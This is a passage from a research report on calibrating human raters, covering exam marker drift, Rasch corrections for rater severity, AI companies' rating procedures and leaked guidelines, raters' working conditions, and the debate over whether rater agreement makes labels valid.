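A rater's severity can change during a marking session. Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed raters of an exam essay through five successive periods and found that their severities drifted towards the average. Team leaders were giving the raters feedback, which may have caused the drift. They had planned to compare raters with and without feedback, but the comparison failed, probably because the leaders let the two conditions mix. Some of the drift could also be regression to the mean.

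A much larger American record shows no general decline in accuracy. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 1,329 raters who scored short written answers from 0 to 2 in 2017. They worked for Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company that also produced the study. Gold questions made up 5% of the work and provided 644,670 comparisons with expert scores. Raters differed from the expert score by about 0.15 points on average, and this changed little over the weeks, although individual raters varied considerably from day to day.

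Differences between raters explained about 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between answers explained 22%, as some answers were harder to score than others. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained. The study measured the size of each error but not its direction, so a harsh rater and a generous one could appear equally accurate. The 3% figure therefore doesn't show that raters differed little in severity.

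Drift between years is harder to predict for one rater than for a whole group. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. A rater's severity and consistency in one year poorly predicted their severity and consistency in the next. The group was more stable when the same raters returned than after newcomers had replaced many of them.

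In Finland, 104 raters scored nearly 60,000 people in a speaking test over 45 sessions between 2009 and 2019. *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, 2024) found that the raters as a group became somewhat more lenient, and that the lead examiner and whether training and rating took place remotely could affect the ratings. A companion paper, *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, 2024), reports that raters became slightly more lenient with experience, and that those who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent. Raters who skipped sessions may have been less careful to begin with, so the gaps may not have caused the inconsistency.

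Drift can be real but too small to matter much to students. In another American programme, maths scoring was stable over the years, while raters of English answers became slightly harsher on some measures and more lenient on others. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports a total effect of less than one point on scales that ran to several hundred points.

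None of these studies compared schedules for recalibration, so there is no evidence for a particular interval, such as every two weeks. The records support recalibrating raters at the start of each new session and taking extra care with anyone who has missed a session. Individual raters also vary from day to day, so hidden checks need to continue throughout the work. England does all of this, except perhaps taking extra care with raters who return after a gap.

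### The many-facet Rasch model

A board that adjusts a harsh marker's scores needs to know how harsh the marker is. It can't just compare average marks, because one marker may have been sent weaker essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre published in 1989, estimates the quality of the essays and the severity of the markers together. In a common form, it is:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

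Here Pₖ is the probability that an essay gets mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets mark k − 1. θ is the essay's quality, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, ρ is the marker's severity, and the threshold τₖ is how hard it is to move from mark k − 1 to mark k. All four are in logits, the units of log odds. If one marker is a logit more severe than another, an essay's odds of getting a 4 rather than a 3 are lower by a factor of about 2.7 with the more severe marker.

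Suppose two essays are marked from 1 to 5 on one criterion:

| | Marker | Mark | Marker's severity (ρ) | Essay's estimated quality (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | Harsh | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Essay B | Generous | 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Both markers have also scored 30 other essays, and the generous one averaged about a mark and a half higher. From those essays, the model estimates a severity ρ of 1.5 for the harsher marker and −1.5 for the generous one. With δ at 0 and the four thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a mark of 3 fits best when θ − ρ is 0, so essay A's quality is 0 + 1.5, or 1.5. A mark of 4 fits best when θ − ρ is about 2, so essay B's quality is about 2 − 1.5, or 0.5. The model therefore estimates that essay A is better, even though it got the lower mark.

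The model predicts that if the markers had swapped essays, A would most likely have got a 4 or 5 from the generous marker, and B a 2 or 3 from the harsh one.

The new order is far from certain, because each essay has only one mark. The gap in quality is 1 logit, with a standard error of about 2. The model can correct for a harsh marker, but not for a one-off misjudgment of essay B. A second mark for each essay would help with that.

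The 30 shared essays are essential. If the two markers had no essays in common, and no chain of other markers connected them, the model couldn't distinguish a harsh marker from one who had weaker essays. Seeds can provide these links, since many examiners mark the same ones.

The basic model also assumes that a marker's severity stays the same from the first essay to the last, but the records of drift suggest otherwise. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises this assumption and extends the model to allow for the order in which people rate. By contrast, *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a stricter tradition, in which poor fit is a warning about the raters, the items or the concept being measured, and the analyst shouldn't change the model to improve the fit.

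*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that people who label online comments don't have to give identical scores if a model can correct for their severity. Each rater only has to interpret the questions consistently, so that one number can describe their severity. On this view, an employer who trains everyone to agree may be doing more training than necessary.

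### Correcting human ratings of AI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected several years earlier. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models, from human writers, and from a program that copied an article's first three sentences.

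The raters didn't agree especially well, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low figures to scores bunching at the top of the scale, as Sayyad and colleagues did. But even for accuracy, 22.6% of paired scores were more than a point apart.

Their version of the model gives each rater a severity and a separate set of thresholds. Widely spaced thresholds suggest centrality, a tendency to use the middle of the scale. Three raters were mostly lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also stood out for centrality.

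Correcting the scores changed the ranking of the AI models. T5, a large model, had the highest raw average, followed by a model trained on summaries of the same kind of news article and then one trained with human feedback. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores had misrepresented the models because some had harsher raters than others.

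Suppose one rater is 1.5 points harsher than everyone else and supplies 40% of the scores for one model but 5% for another. The first model's average falls by 0.6 points and the second's by less than 0.1, so two equally good models appear about half a point apart. If the rater supplies the same share of the scores for both models, both averages fall equally and the comparison is unaffected.

In OpenAI's data, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so much of the effect of rater severity should have cancelled out before any correction. That makes the large change in the ranking surprising.

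The method may be part of the reason. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to the summaries from each source, and each model has its own zero point. If the analyst sets the average severity to zero each time, the estimates for a source aren't corrected for raters who were unusually harsh overall. The paper doesn't explain how they put the 19 sets of estimates on a common scale. They could have fitted one model to all the summaries, then averaged the estimated quality for each source.

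They call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. They show that the choice of model can change which AI system looks best, but they have no independent measure of quality to show that the corrected ranking is more accurate. A larger panel could provide one by rescoring a sample of the summaries.

### Career markers and temporary raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that AI companies need such corrections more than examination boards do. Large testing organisations have big pools of highly trained raters, many of whom do the work for years, and some research has found few large rater effects among them. AI companies often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects. Their pools may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can distort the results more.

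The argument about size is sound, since one harsh rater matters more among 15 than among 1,500. The argument about careers is weaker. In the American record, new raters were as accurate as those who had worked on nine or more projects, and teachers were no more accurate than other raters. Performance on the qualification test predicted accuracy only slightly. Eckes also found that exam raters are not always equally severe. The benefit of a permanent workforce may come mostly from keeping the group together, as in the national English exam.

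Even temporary raters in the American programme had a degree, training, a qualification test, hidden checks and a team leader. An AI company that hires temporary raters without these safeguards shouldn't expect the same results.

Exam markers also have an easier task in one respect, because thousands of students answer the same question. A marker can learn the typical mistakes, and the board can choose seeds from answers to that question. A rater of AI answers may see a new question every time, so feedback about one answer may not help with the next.

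As a second safeguard, senior examiners compare students' work with that of previous years after most of the marking is done, then set new grade boundaries. If every marker has become a little more generous, the examiners can raise the boundaries to compensate. A company that compares its models' average scores from month to month has no such safeguard unless its raters rescore some old answers.

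The Rasch correction also works best when raters disagree only about how strict to be. But some people who rate AI answers prefer short ones, and others prefer detail. If a rater gives long answers low scores, the model may classify that rater as severe and raise all of their scores, even though their scores for short answers were already high enough.

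## How AI companies manage their raters, and what raters report

Public evidence about the people who rate AI answers comes from research papers, leaked instructions and the raters themselves. England's exam regulator publishes figures on how closely markers follow the definitive marks, but no regulator does this for AI raters.

### OpenAI's procedures from 2019 to 2022

For OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four texts, and the labelling company Scale AI handled quality control. Scale AI sometimes checked raters against a small number of gold answers from the researchers. Raters and researchers made the same choice 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. Guessing would give 25% on either task.

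OpenAI trained its raters more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers compared many pairs of summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few raters, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters did paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had preferred and why. These comparisons worked as visible gold questions. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

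In the main phase, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the original post. This exposed ambiguous wording that they might have overlooked after reading the post. They then recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let OpenAI measure agreement and show raters where they had differed. Raters could discuss difficult cases in a chat room or at office hours, and sometimes on a video call with a researcher. OpenAI dismissed the lowest performers.

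On the comparisons that researchers had checked most, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Guessing would give 50% agreement, so 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but those judgements were no longer independent.

Combining three raters' answers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone were equally accurate and made independent errors, it would have risen to about 78%. The raters' mistakes therefore seem to have been mostly random rather than shared. OpenAI still collected only one rating for most comparisons, to cover more of them. It also found that leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't make its reward model more accurate.

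*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that a second rater often commented in detail on the first rater's work, and that the first rater had a chance to respond.

OpenAI screened raters more formally for InstructGPT, a model it trained to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria. Applicants had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which AI answers were best. They also had to write good responses to sensitive requests and say which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI aimed for 75% agreement on the first two criteria and an average writing score of 6 out of 7, but made the final choice subjectively.

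The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Unscreened raters hired through the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time. Raters who pass a demanding test therefore won't necessarily agree with each other more than raters who never took it. The screening may still have been useful, since it tested for sensitivity and for agreement with researchers, and the two groups may have judged different comparisons.

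OpenAI also changed the instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent. Raters had to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore rate a useful-looking answer with one invented fact above a cautious answer in the training data and below it in the evaluation.

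### Nvidia's datasets and the ratings it removed

Later models came with less information. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) complain that Meta reported using 10 million samples to refine Llama 3 but gave few details about them. Their employer, the chip company Nvidia, publishes its datasets along with the guidelines.

For Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, about 1,000 American raters hired through Scale AI scored AI answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. At least three people rated each answer. If their scores for helpfulness were more than two points apart, two more people rated it, and Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed best. Scale AI had at least two people review each rating, and it removed the work of raters it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Nvidia then dropped about 10% of the samples, whose remaining scores were still too far apart.

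The table gives weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clarifications and checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the first increase probably reflects better guidelines. Nvidia and Scale AI clarified, for example, whether coherence depends on earlier parts of a conversation, and how to judge helpfulness when the user's request is unclear. But in the same period they also removed ratings that disagreed with the rest, and the table can't separate the two effects. By the end, they had excluded about half of all the ratings. (Coherence also started at a disadvantage, because nearly all the answers were coherent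 and bunched scores depress kappa.)

Keeping only the most similar ratings can make raters appear to agree when they don't. Suppose five people answer a yes/no question by tossing a coin. At least three will always give the same answer, so if the organisation keeps three that match, its records will show perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker when the scale has more points or when only some items get five ratings, but it still inflates agreement.

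Nvidia's rule can also discard the scores of raters who were right. Suppose the first three raters give an answer 4, 3 and 0 for helpfulness, and the two extra raters give it 4 and 1. The rule keeps 4, 4 and 3. If the raters who gave 0 and 1 did so because they had noticed an invented fact, the finished dataset won't show that anyone noticed it. An adjudicator who read their reasons could have caught the error.

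Nvidia used a similar rule for a larger dataset. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of AI answers. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. Raters graded each pair on a six-point scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They skipped items outside their group's expertise, so a general rater who received a request for non-trivial code had to flag it instead of guessing.

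Weighted kappa for the finished dataset was 0.890. The researchers attribute this to strict recruitment and quality control, and to the removal of outlying ratings and disputed items, but they don't report kappa before the removal. An employer with similar recruitment standards who kept every rating should therefore expect a lower figure.

Nvidia's data also suggest that labelling companies can teach raters different habits. Scale AI's raters mostly said one answer was clearly better. Raters from the translation company Translated, who handled the other languages, more often said the two were close. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to make stronger judgements, but the other languages also had easier questions, which could have made the answers more alike. Having both companies rate some of the same items would have separated the two explanations.

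An earlier Nvidia paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), looked at raters' written reasons. An AI model sorted them, and 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, while only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper takes this as a sign that the guidelines kept raters focused on substance, but the evidence is weak because raters know which reasons their employer wants to read. Someone who prefers a long answer because it looks impressive can still write that it was more complete.

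### Experts who grade AI work

Some recent tests use professionals as raters. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' work with that of people in 44 occupations. Experts needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Graders from the relevant occupation ranked the work without knowing who or what had produced it, and explained their choices in detail.

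GDPval's expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's summary raters had, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because GDPval's tasks were much longer and harder to judge. The comparisons also weren't completely blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so a grader could have recognised a favourite company's work.

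Experts took more than an hour on average to grade one comparison. When OpenAI tested a model, it collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, that is nearly 2,000 hours of expert time, which is a strong reason to automate the grading. OpenAI trained an AI model to grade comparisons, and its grades agreed with the experts' 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

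Medical experts disagree too. OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well AI models answer health questions, and physicians decided whether each answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they said yes 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa was a little under 0.4.

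Replacing the most unusual physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. But the 2.4% covers only a physician's general tendency to say yes or no. A careless physician who was too harsh on some answers and too lenient on others could say yes about as often as other physicians, and those errors would fall in the unexplained 81.8%.

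The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. An organisation could therefore avoid some disputes by adding missing details, such as the patient's age, before anyone rates the answer. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes would remain.

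### From qualification to removal

AI companies often buy ratings from labelling companies or manage large pools of freelancers. Suppliers may first have to compete for the work. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a study of AI models as graders, researchers recruited four candidate teams for one type of work and five for another. They reviewed mistakes from the pilot with the selected teams and clarified the guidelines before the main work began.

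Individual raters then have to qualify. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on software that generates videos of people, describes more than 100 freelance raters who had to complete calibration exercises before production work. Reviewers checked random samples of the raters' work and settled disagreements. A third group wrote the guidelines and used the results to improve them. Raters earned a bonus for agreeing with the reviewers and had to repeat calibration exercises if their agreement fell too low.

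*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a system in which reviewers also had money at stake. Raters of video captions received basic pay, plus a bonus if their work was correct. Reviewers received basic pay if they found no errors and earned a bonus for fixing one, but lost money if their correction was wrong. Raters could ask an auditor to regrade disputed work, and the auditor also checked random samples of the reviewers' decisions. A rater who did well on three batches (about 100 videos) could become a reviewer, while one whose accuracy stayed low could be stopped early and sent back for more training.

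The penalty for wrong corrections matters because reviewers who are paid only for finding mistakes have a reason to find too many. The right to request a regrade also protects raters from this. But in most descriptions of these systems, reviewers seem to look at the rater's answer before forming their own. They may accept a borderline answer they would not have chosen themselves, which makes agreement between raters and reviewers look higher than it would in a blind test. Raters who get a bonus for matching reviewers can also learn the reviewers' habits, as players in Yandex's game learned to predict their partners.

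The company that orders the ratings can take part in the checks. For *SAM 3* (2025), which describes Meta's software for finding objects in images, researchers met the labelling company every week, kept a spreadsheet of rulings on unusual cases, and frequently added new cases to the guidelines. They report that this helped the labelling company give individual raters feedback and reduced repeated errors, but they don't say by how much.

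In the video caption project, training raters cost more than the ratings, which was the main reason the researchers stopped at about 4,000 videos. A labelling company with the same costs can save a lot of money by shortening the training or not paying for it.

### Leaked instructions

Companies' internal documents contain some rules that research papers rarely mention. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September, reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the chatbot's replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed that it also uses human reviewers. OpenAI's responses dealt mostly with privacy. It said it tries to remove personal details before contractors see a conversation, but admitted that some get through.

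According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, contractors first summarise what the user wanted, then criticise several possible replies and score each from 1 to 7. The summaries can show whether two raters disagreed about the reply or understood the request differently. The guidelines penalise flattery, too many emoji and claims to human experience. For example, ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but it mustn't claim to be a chef.

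Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that the contractors don't judge factual accuracy, apart from obvious mistakes. This could make it easier for the contractors to agree, much as Google's separate scales do for search results. But a polite, modest reply that gives a wrong train time could still get a high score, so OpenAI would need other raters or automatic tests to catch the error.

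One reviewer said that the Project Lily guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. The changes are easy to believe, since OpenAI reported changing its instructions in 2022 and Meta did the same for SAM 3, but the claim about contradictions is one person's opinion. If the guidelines do contradict themselves, raters would find it harder to learn a common standard, because two careful people could follow different rules and both be correct. Frequent changes also make gold questions less reliable unless somebody updates the answers each time.

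Another leak showed how Surge AI, which supplies raters to AI companies, tried to define safe behaviour. Inc. magazine obtained the company's guidelines, last updated in July 2024, and Futurism described some of the rulings. A chatbot had to refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push a "gay agenda", but it could tell a joke about gay people if the joke wasn't insulting. It had to refuse to explain how to break into an office building, but it could explain in general terms how burglars avoid security and look for unsecured entrances.

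Like the examples in Google's search guidelines, these rulings place similar requests on opposite sides of a line, so raters don't have to rely entirely on their own sense of what is harmful. Raters may still disagree about whether "look for an unlocked loading door" is general advice or instructions. Surge AI replied that the document was several years old, was used only for internal research and contained deliberately provocative examples. The leak therefore shows how the company thought about such cases, but not which rules its raters follow now.

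### Raters who may not skip a task

Raters of Google's AI model Gemini who worked for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic used to be allowed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, they received a new instruction: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, they now had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could skip a task only if a lot of information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

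Google replied that raters also judge style and format. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure performance in aggregate. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were supposed to score only what they understood.

That answer holds if Google stores the scores separately and uses the notes. A rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about a drug is well organised, and Google can ignore their view of the dose. It fails if the rating is a single overall score, because two people who know nothing about the drug might both give a clear but dangerous answer a 4, and their agreement would hide the problem. The leaked instruction doesn't show how Google used the ratings. Google's own search guidelines let raters release tasks they can't judge, and Nvidia required its raters to flag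 them, so the rule for Gemini was stricter than both.

### Raters who use AI to do their ratings

AI companies usually forbid raters to use AI for their work. Nvidia's raters could look up facts with a search engine but couldn't use a language model, and Scale AI and Translated took measures to enforce the ban. OpenAI's contractors have a similar rule, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One of the documents mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors.

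The ban also covers contractors who review other people's work. They may not use AI to write feedback, correct their grammar or translate. They also may not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and must judge the whole pattern rather than a single clue.

Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened all the time. A rater who admitted using AI shared an apparent termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used one. There is good evidence for the ban and the dismissals, but "all the time" is one contractor's impression.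 OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

When raters use AI, calibration suffers even if the AI is as accurate as they are, because their errors become less independent. Suppose two raters answer yes/no questions with 80% accuracy and make independent mistakes. They will agree 68% of the time. If both copy their answers from the same AI model, which is also right 80% of the time, they will agree on everything and be no more accurate. Methods like Dawid and Skene's give more weight to raters who tend to match others, so the copiers could get extra weight.

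A few copiers would be hard to notice from agreement alone. If one rater in five copies from the same model, only one pair in 25 consists of two copiers, and average agreement rises from 68% to about 69%. Hidden gold questions wouldn't catch them either, since they would score the same as everyone else. Wang and colleagues note in their paper on HelpSteer3 that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, tends to prefer its own answers, so a rater who asks ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT may be giving OpenAI its own model's preferences.

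Reviewers will also accuse some honest people. In the experiment on GPT-3 described earlier, training barely helped people identify machine writing. OpenAI's reviewers have an easier task, because they can look at many answers and at how quickly someone works. But suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that reviewers catch 70% of them while wrongly suspecting 3% of everyone else. They would accuse 700 people correctly and 270 wrongly, so more than a quarter of the accusations would be false. (No public figures exist for either error rate.)

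An accused rater may find it hard to object, because OpenAI instructs reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." It reasons that people who know the clues can avoid them. Appen's clients make a similar choice when they turn off feedback on test questions to stop raters from sharing answers. In both cases the employer withholds feedback to protect its checks, so a rater who writes in a repetitive style or works fast for good reasons can't learn what to change.

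### What raters say about their work

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* contains the largest set of raters' accounts in these sources. TechEquity, an advocacy group, and a union of workers at Google's parent company surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. At least one of the workers they quote rated Google's search results.

| Reported by data workers | Share |
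|---|---|
| Regularly get tasks for which they aren't adequately trained | 87% |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Spend more than eight hours a week waiting | 26% |
| Receive pay for time when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | 86% |

The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. A worker with those figures who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns about $11.76 an hour. Many workers have an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to complete the work accurately. Workers in the study also complained about unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics.

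The survey is good evidence that these conditions are common among the people who answered, but it can't establish how common they are among all AI raters. A union that campaigns for better conditions ran it, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The 87% may therefore be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of 160, which would be about 5 points. "Adequately trained" also depends on each worker's own standard.

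Press interviews contain similar complaints. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* quotes a worker who had told The Guardian about vague instructions, minimal training and unrealistic time limits. The article's writer, who had done rating work for several companies, also found the time too short. Other accounts are more favourable. Project Lily reportedly pays over $50 an hour, and a journalist in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* said checking AI videos gave him financial stability, although he wasn't using his journalism skills.

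Raters who aren't paid to study the guidelines have a reason to skim them, and may learn only enough of the rules to pass the qualification test. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2020 by paying raters for training and paying them an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

Time limits matter most in live work, when raters have to check facts and look up rules. Suppose a rater has four minutes for an answer containing six factual claims, and each claim takes two minutes to verify. The rater can check at most two, with no time left to reread the definition of a score of 3. If everyone under the same deadline judges by length and fluency instead, agreement between raters may even rise. GDPval's experts, by contrast, spent over an hour on one comparison.

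Unclear metrics weaken feedback. A rater whose quality score drops from 92% to 84% can't correct the problem without knowing which answers were wrong, and may instead copy whatever reviewers seem to like. Unpaid waiting could also affect calibration if experienced raters leave for steadier work and the company has to keep training replacements.

The labelling companies describe better conditions. In Nvidia's paper, Scale AI promises fair, competitive and openly listed pay, support at any hour, and an anonymous hotline for raters' concerns. Translated says that active raters earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad reviews. These accounts and the survey could both be accurate, since each company describes only itself and the survey covers workers at various employers.

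Neither the companies' procedures nor the raters' complaints show how often ratings are wrong, because supervisors may ignore good rules and raters may do careful work under bad conditions. Measuring the error rate would require independent experts to judge a random sample, drawn before any filtering, without seeing the original scores. Alim and colleagues did something close to this with their Bangla comments, but they checked the final labels, after adjudication had already corrected some mistakes. None of the accounts from OpenAI, Google or their suppliers includes a comparable audit.

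Deliberate bad work shows the need for one most clearly. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes answered at random or purposely picked the worst answer. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference among hundreds of raters, but felt they were "getting paid to make AI worse", according to IBTimes Australia.

One such person would do little harm to a large dataset. If 99 raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and the hundredth deliberately reverses every choice, overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.4%. Gold questions should expose anyone who does this all the time. On a ten-question test with a pass mark of 8, someone who picks at random between two answers passes about 5% of the time, and someone who reverses every choice passes less than once in 10,000 attempts. A person who sabotages only some of the work is much harder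 to catch, especially on questions of taste, where the employer can't easily prove that the rater didn't honestly prefer the worst answer.

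## Whether agreement makes ratings valid, and fit to train on

An auditor can't count the wrong ratings without knowing the correct ones, and people disagree about how many items have a correct rating. Some employers want rules strict enough that every careful rater gives the same rating. Critics reply that such rules can hide real disagreements.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view spelled out in the guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they give their own views, as in a survey. To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

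| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Because the assignment was random, this experiment is better evidence that guidelines raise agreement than the before-and-after reports. The short definition did not raise agreement. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal views, so they probably relied on their own views too. But the experiment can't show that the second group was better at finding hateful posts, because its guidelines defined "hateful".

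### The case for strict rules

Strict rules make scores from different raters comparable. Suppose a company tests one model in March and another in June, with different raters each time. If each rater uses their own idea of what is harmful, the second model may look safer only because the June raters are more tolerant. A fixed rule makes this much less likely.

Written rules also make an organisation accountable. People who read Surge AI's leaked guidelines could object to a specific written ruling on jokes about gay people. Critics have much less to dispute when ratings come from a majority vote among raters with unstated standards.

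A written target is also easier to correct. When raters disagree under a prescriptive scheme, either someone has misapplied a rule or the rules have a gap, and the organisation can fix either problem. Under a descriptive scheme, disagreement could be a difference of opinion or a careless reading. Agreement statistics can't distinguish between the two, so they are a poor measure of quality under a descriptive scheme.

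Somebody still has to choose the view that everyone will apply, and people with less power may have no say in it. Strict rules don't remove personal judgement, since no guidelines cover every case. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which special instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't eliminate it.

### Agreement that the rules create

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) disputes seven "myths" about annotation, including the beliefs that each item has one true answer and that detailed guidelines help. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force raters to make choices the raters don't think are valid.

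One of their examples is a sentence about Monica Lewinsky, who "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Raters had to label the relation between her and the capital. The project's guidelines told them to assume that geographic relations don't change, so the official answer was that she was located in the capital, even though she had evidently left. Raters who follow this rule will agree with each other, but software trained on their labels will learn to label people as located in places they have left.

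Aroyo and Welty prefer to have many people label each sentence and to keep the whole distribution of answers. For a sentence describing antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, everybody chose "treats". For another, about people using the insecticide DDT against the insects that spread typhus because antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, raters were split between "treats" and "prevents". The split shows that the second sentence is a poor example of either relation, which one person's label would have hidden. However, the distribution took about 15 people per sentence to settle, whereas the standard practice, by their account, is for only one person to label the vast majority of examples.

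They also found that medical experts were no more accurate than the crowd (79% against 81%). The experts tended to label relations they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express them. For the label "associated with", the experts were right 31% of the time and the crowd 87%.

An article that recommends two weeks in bed for back pain is wrong even if 14 of 15 raters like it. Aroyo and Welty conclude that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative, but their own results include an accuracy of 81%, which can only be measured against right answers. Their system also classifies workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with everyone else, so it could exclude the one rater who keeps noticing false claims.

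Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, takes a more moderate position, separating errors, such as lapses of attention, from "human label variation", in which more than one answer is plausible. For example, raters may reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, but usually not about whether a picture contains a bird. Plank cites a study of sentence interpretation that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

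Plank wants researchers to publish every rater's label and to test models against the distribution. Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic. One model gives a 60% probability that it is toxic, and another gives 95%. Both match the majority, so a test of accuracy treats them as equal. Cross-entropy doesn't. It takes the probability that the model gave to each rater's answer and averages the negative logarithms, so lower is better:

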